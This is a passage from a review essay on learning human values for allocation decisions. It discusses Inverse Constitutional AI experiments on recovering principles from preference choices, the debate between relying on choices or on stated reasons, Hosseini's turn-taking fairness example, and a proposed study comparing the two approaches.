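5. The program discards principles that seldom apply or do more harm than good, and keeps the best few, usually five.

A language model then receives the final list of principles and tries to reproduce the choices, which guessing would get right half the time. For comparison, the researchers also ask the model which answer is better without giving it any principles.

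| Choices | Reproduced with the principles | Reproduced without them | Tested on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented from rules such as "prefer cats over dogs" | 87% | 38% | No |
| Made by a majority of four people | 68% | 73% | Yes |
| The same majority choices, reversed | 66% | 27% | Yes |
| One user's 12 choices | 93% | 83% | No |
| Another user's 9 choices | 94% | 89% | No |

The first row shows that the method can recover rules the researchers already know. With ordinary human choices, the principles didn't help, because the model's preferences already matched most people's. The results for the two individual users are weak evidence of personal rules, because the improvement was only about one choice for the first user and half a choice, on average, for the second, and the researchers tested the principles on the same choices that had produced them.

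The most revealing result came from reversed choices, where the researchers recorded the less popular answer in each pair as the winner. Nobody had made this set of choices, yet the method found principles that correctly predicted two thirds of the new ones. A written rule can therefore summarise choices well even if nobody held it.

The same caution applies to choices that people actually made. In one set of 7,490 choices, the principle of preferring an answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 58% of the choices it applied to. Hardly anyone would give that as a reason, and people may instead have wanted the extra detail that longer answers tend to have. Findeis and colleagues say that they can't show whether anyone used the principles, and that quite different lists of principles may fit the choices equally well.

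Findeis and colleagues also left out the last two steps and picked principles at random from those that remained. Accuracy fell from 87% to 52% on the invented choices and from 66% to 41% on the reversed ones. The language model had generated each principle to explain a real choice in the data, but most evidently did not help predict the others. The reasons people write after a single choice may also fail to predict their other choices. Researchers could put those reasons through the last two steps to find out which ones do.

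### In defence of choices

A defender of relying on choices could reply that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly criticize simple models of choice. Researchers can let people toss a coin when they are torn, build thresholds into the model, and ask about many different situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that scores are useful because they are compact, and that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a particular context. Allocating a kidney is such a context, because one patient must receive it even if the person deciding finds neither claim stronger.

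Stated reasons and principles also tend to leave out how much each consideration counts, which is what an allocator most needs to know. The public's constitution contains no trade-off between the common good and individual liberty, and a values card lists what to attend to but not how much weight to give each item. The kidney interviews suggested that people may be able to show these weights only by choosing. People also sometimes confabulate their reasons, and the obvious way to catch this is to check the reasons against their choices.

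This is a strong case for collecting choices, and any method that ignores them will probably miss the trade-offs people would make. It is a weaker case for treating choices as the final measure of value. Some participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment revised their choices to fit a rule, and they would have had nothing to correct if their first choices were the measure of what they valued. The corrected choices could be the ones to count, but people made those corrections only because somebody had stated a rule to them in words.

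Choices also need interpreting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The natural explanation is that this person likes apples more, but the purchases fit equally well with the person wanting only that exact sequence of purchases. Researchers rule out the second explanation because they already have some idea why people buy fruit.

### Reasons that other people can check

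Reasons matter to the people receiving the shares as well as to researchers. Hosseini (2024), in *The Fairness Fair*, argues that designers of allocation systems should find out which fairness conditions people regard as fair and give participants explanations they can check for themselves. The paper sets out an agenda and reports no new experiment, but one of its examples shows what a record of payoffs can leave out.

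| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Person 2 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 6 |

Suppose the three people take turns picking their favourite from what is left. Person 1 takes C, person 2 takes D, person 3 takes B, and person 1 gets the last good, A. Their payoffs are 16, 8 and 11. If persons 1 and 2 then swapped C and D, person 1 would still have 16 and person 2 would have 9. The swap is a Pareto improvement, but Hosseini suggests that people may see the first division as fairer because it came from taking turns.

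A researcher who saw only the payoffs would probably call that preference a mistake. If the person explained that everyone had taken turns, the researcher could then ask whether persons 1 and 2 should be free to swap afterwards. Someone who says yes cares about the procedure but does not object to the improvement from swapping.

Hosseini wants systems to offer a "proof of fairness" that ordinary people can follow. This can conflict with privacy, since nobody can check that a division is free of envy without knowing what the others got. Proving fairness is also different from making people feel fairly treated. Hosseini cites an experiment in which people thought divisions were fairer when the researchers removed envy by hiding a few goods than when everything was visible and some envy remained. A system that aimed only at perceived fairness could therefore succeed by hiding things, but not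 if people had to find the division fair after a full explanation.

### Choices and reasons from the same person

None of the three methods compares what a person's choices imply with what that person says. The moral graph and the public constitution use people's stated values but don't test them against the same people's choices. Inverse Constitutional AI uses choices and doesn't ask for reasons. The kidney interviews collected both choices and reasons, but too few choices to compare the two. Morris and colleagues made the comparison, but only for homes and films.

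For allocation, the most useful study would compare two systems built for the same person. One would learn weights from, say, 100 of the person's choices between kidney patients. The other would apply a rule that the person had worked out in an interview, including any exceptions. Researchers would then look for pairs of patients for which the systems give different results and ask the person which result the hospital should follow.

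Both decisions would need an explanation, or people might favour the written rule just because it came with one. The explanations should be equally long and appear in random order, since Hosseini warns that length, order and framing may affect how people judge them. The person should also not know which decision came from the interview, or they might defend it only because they remember saying it.
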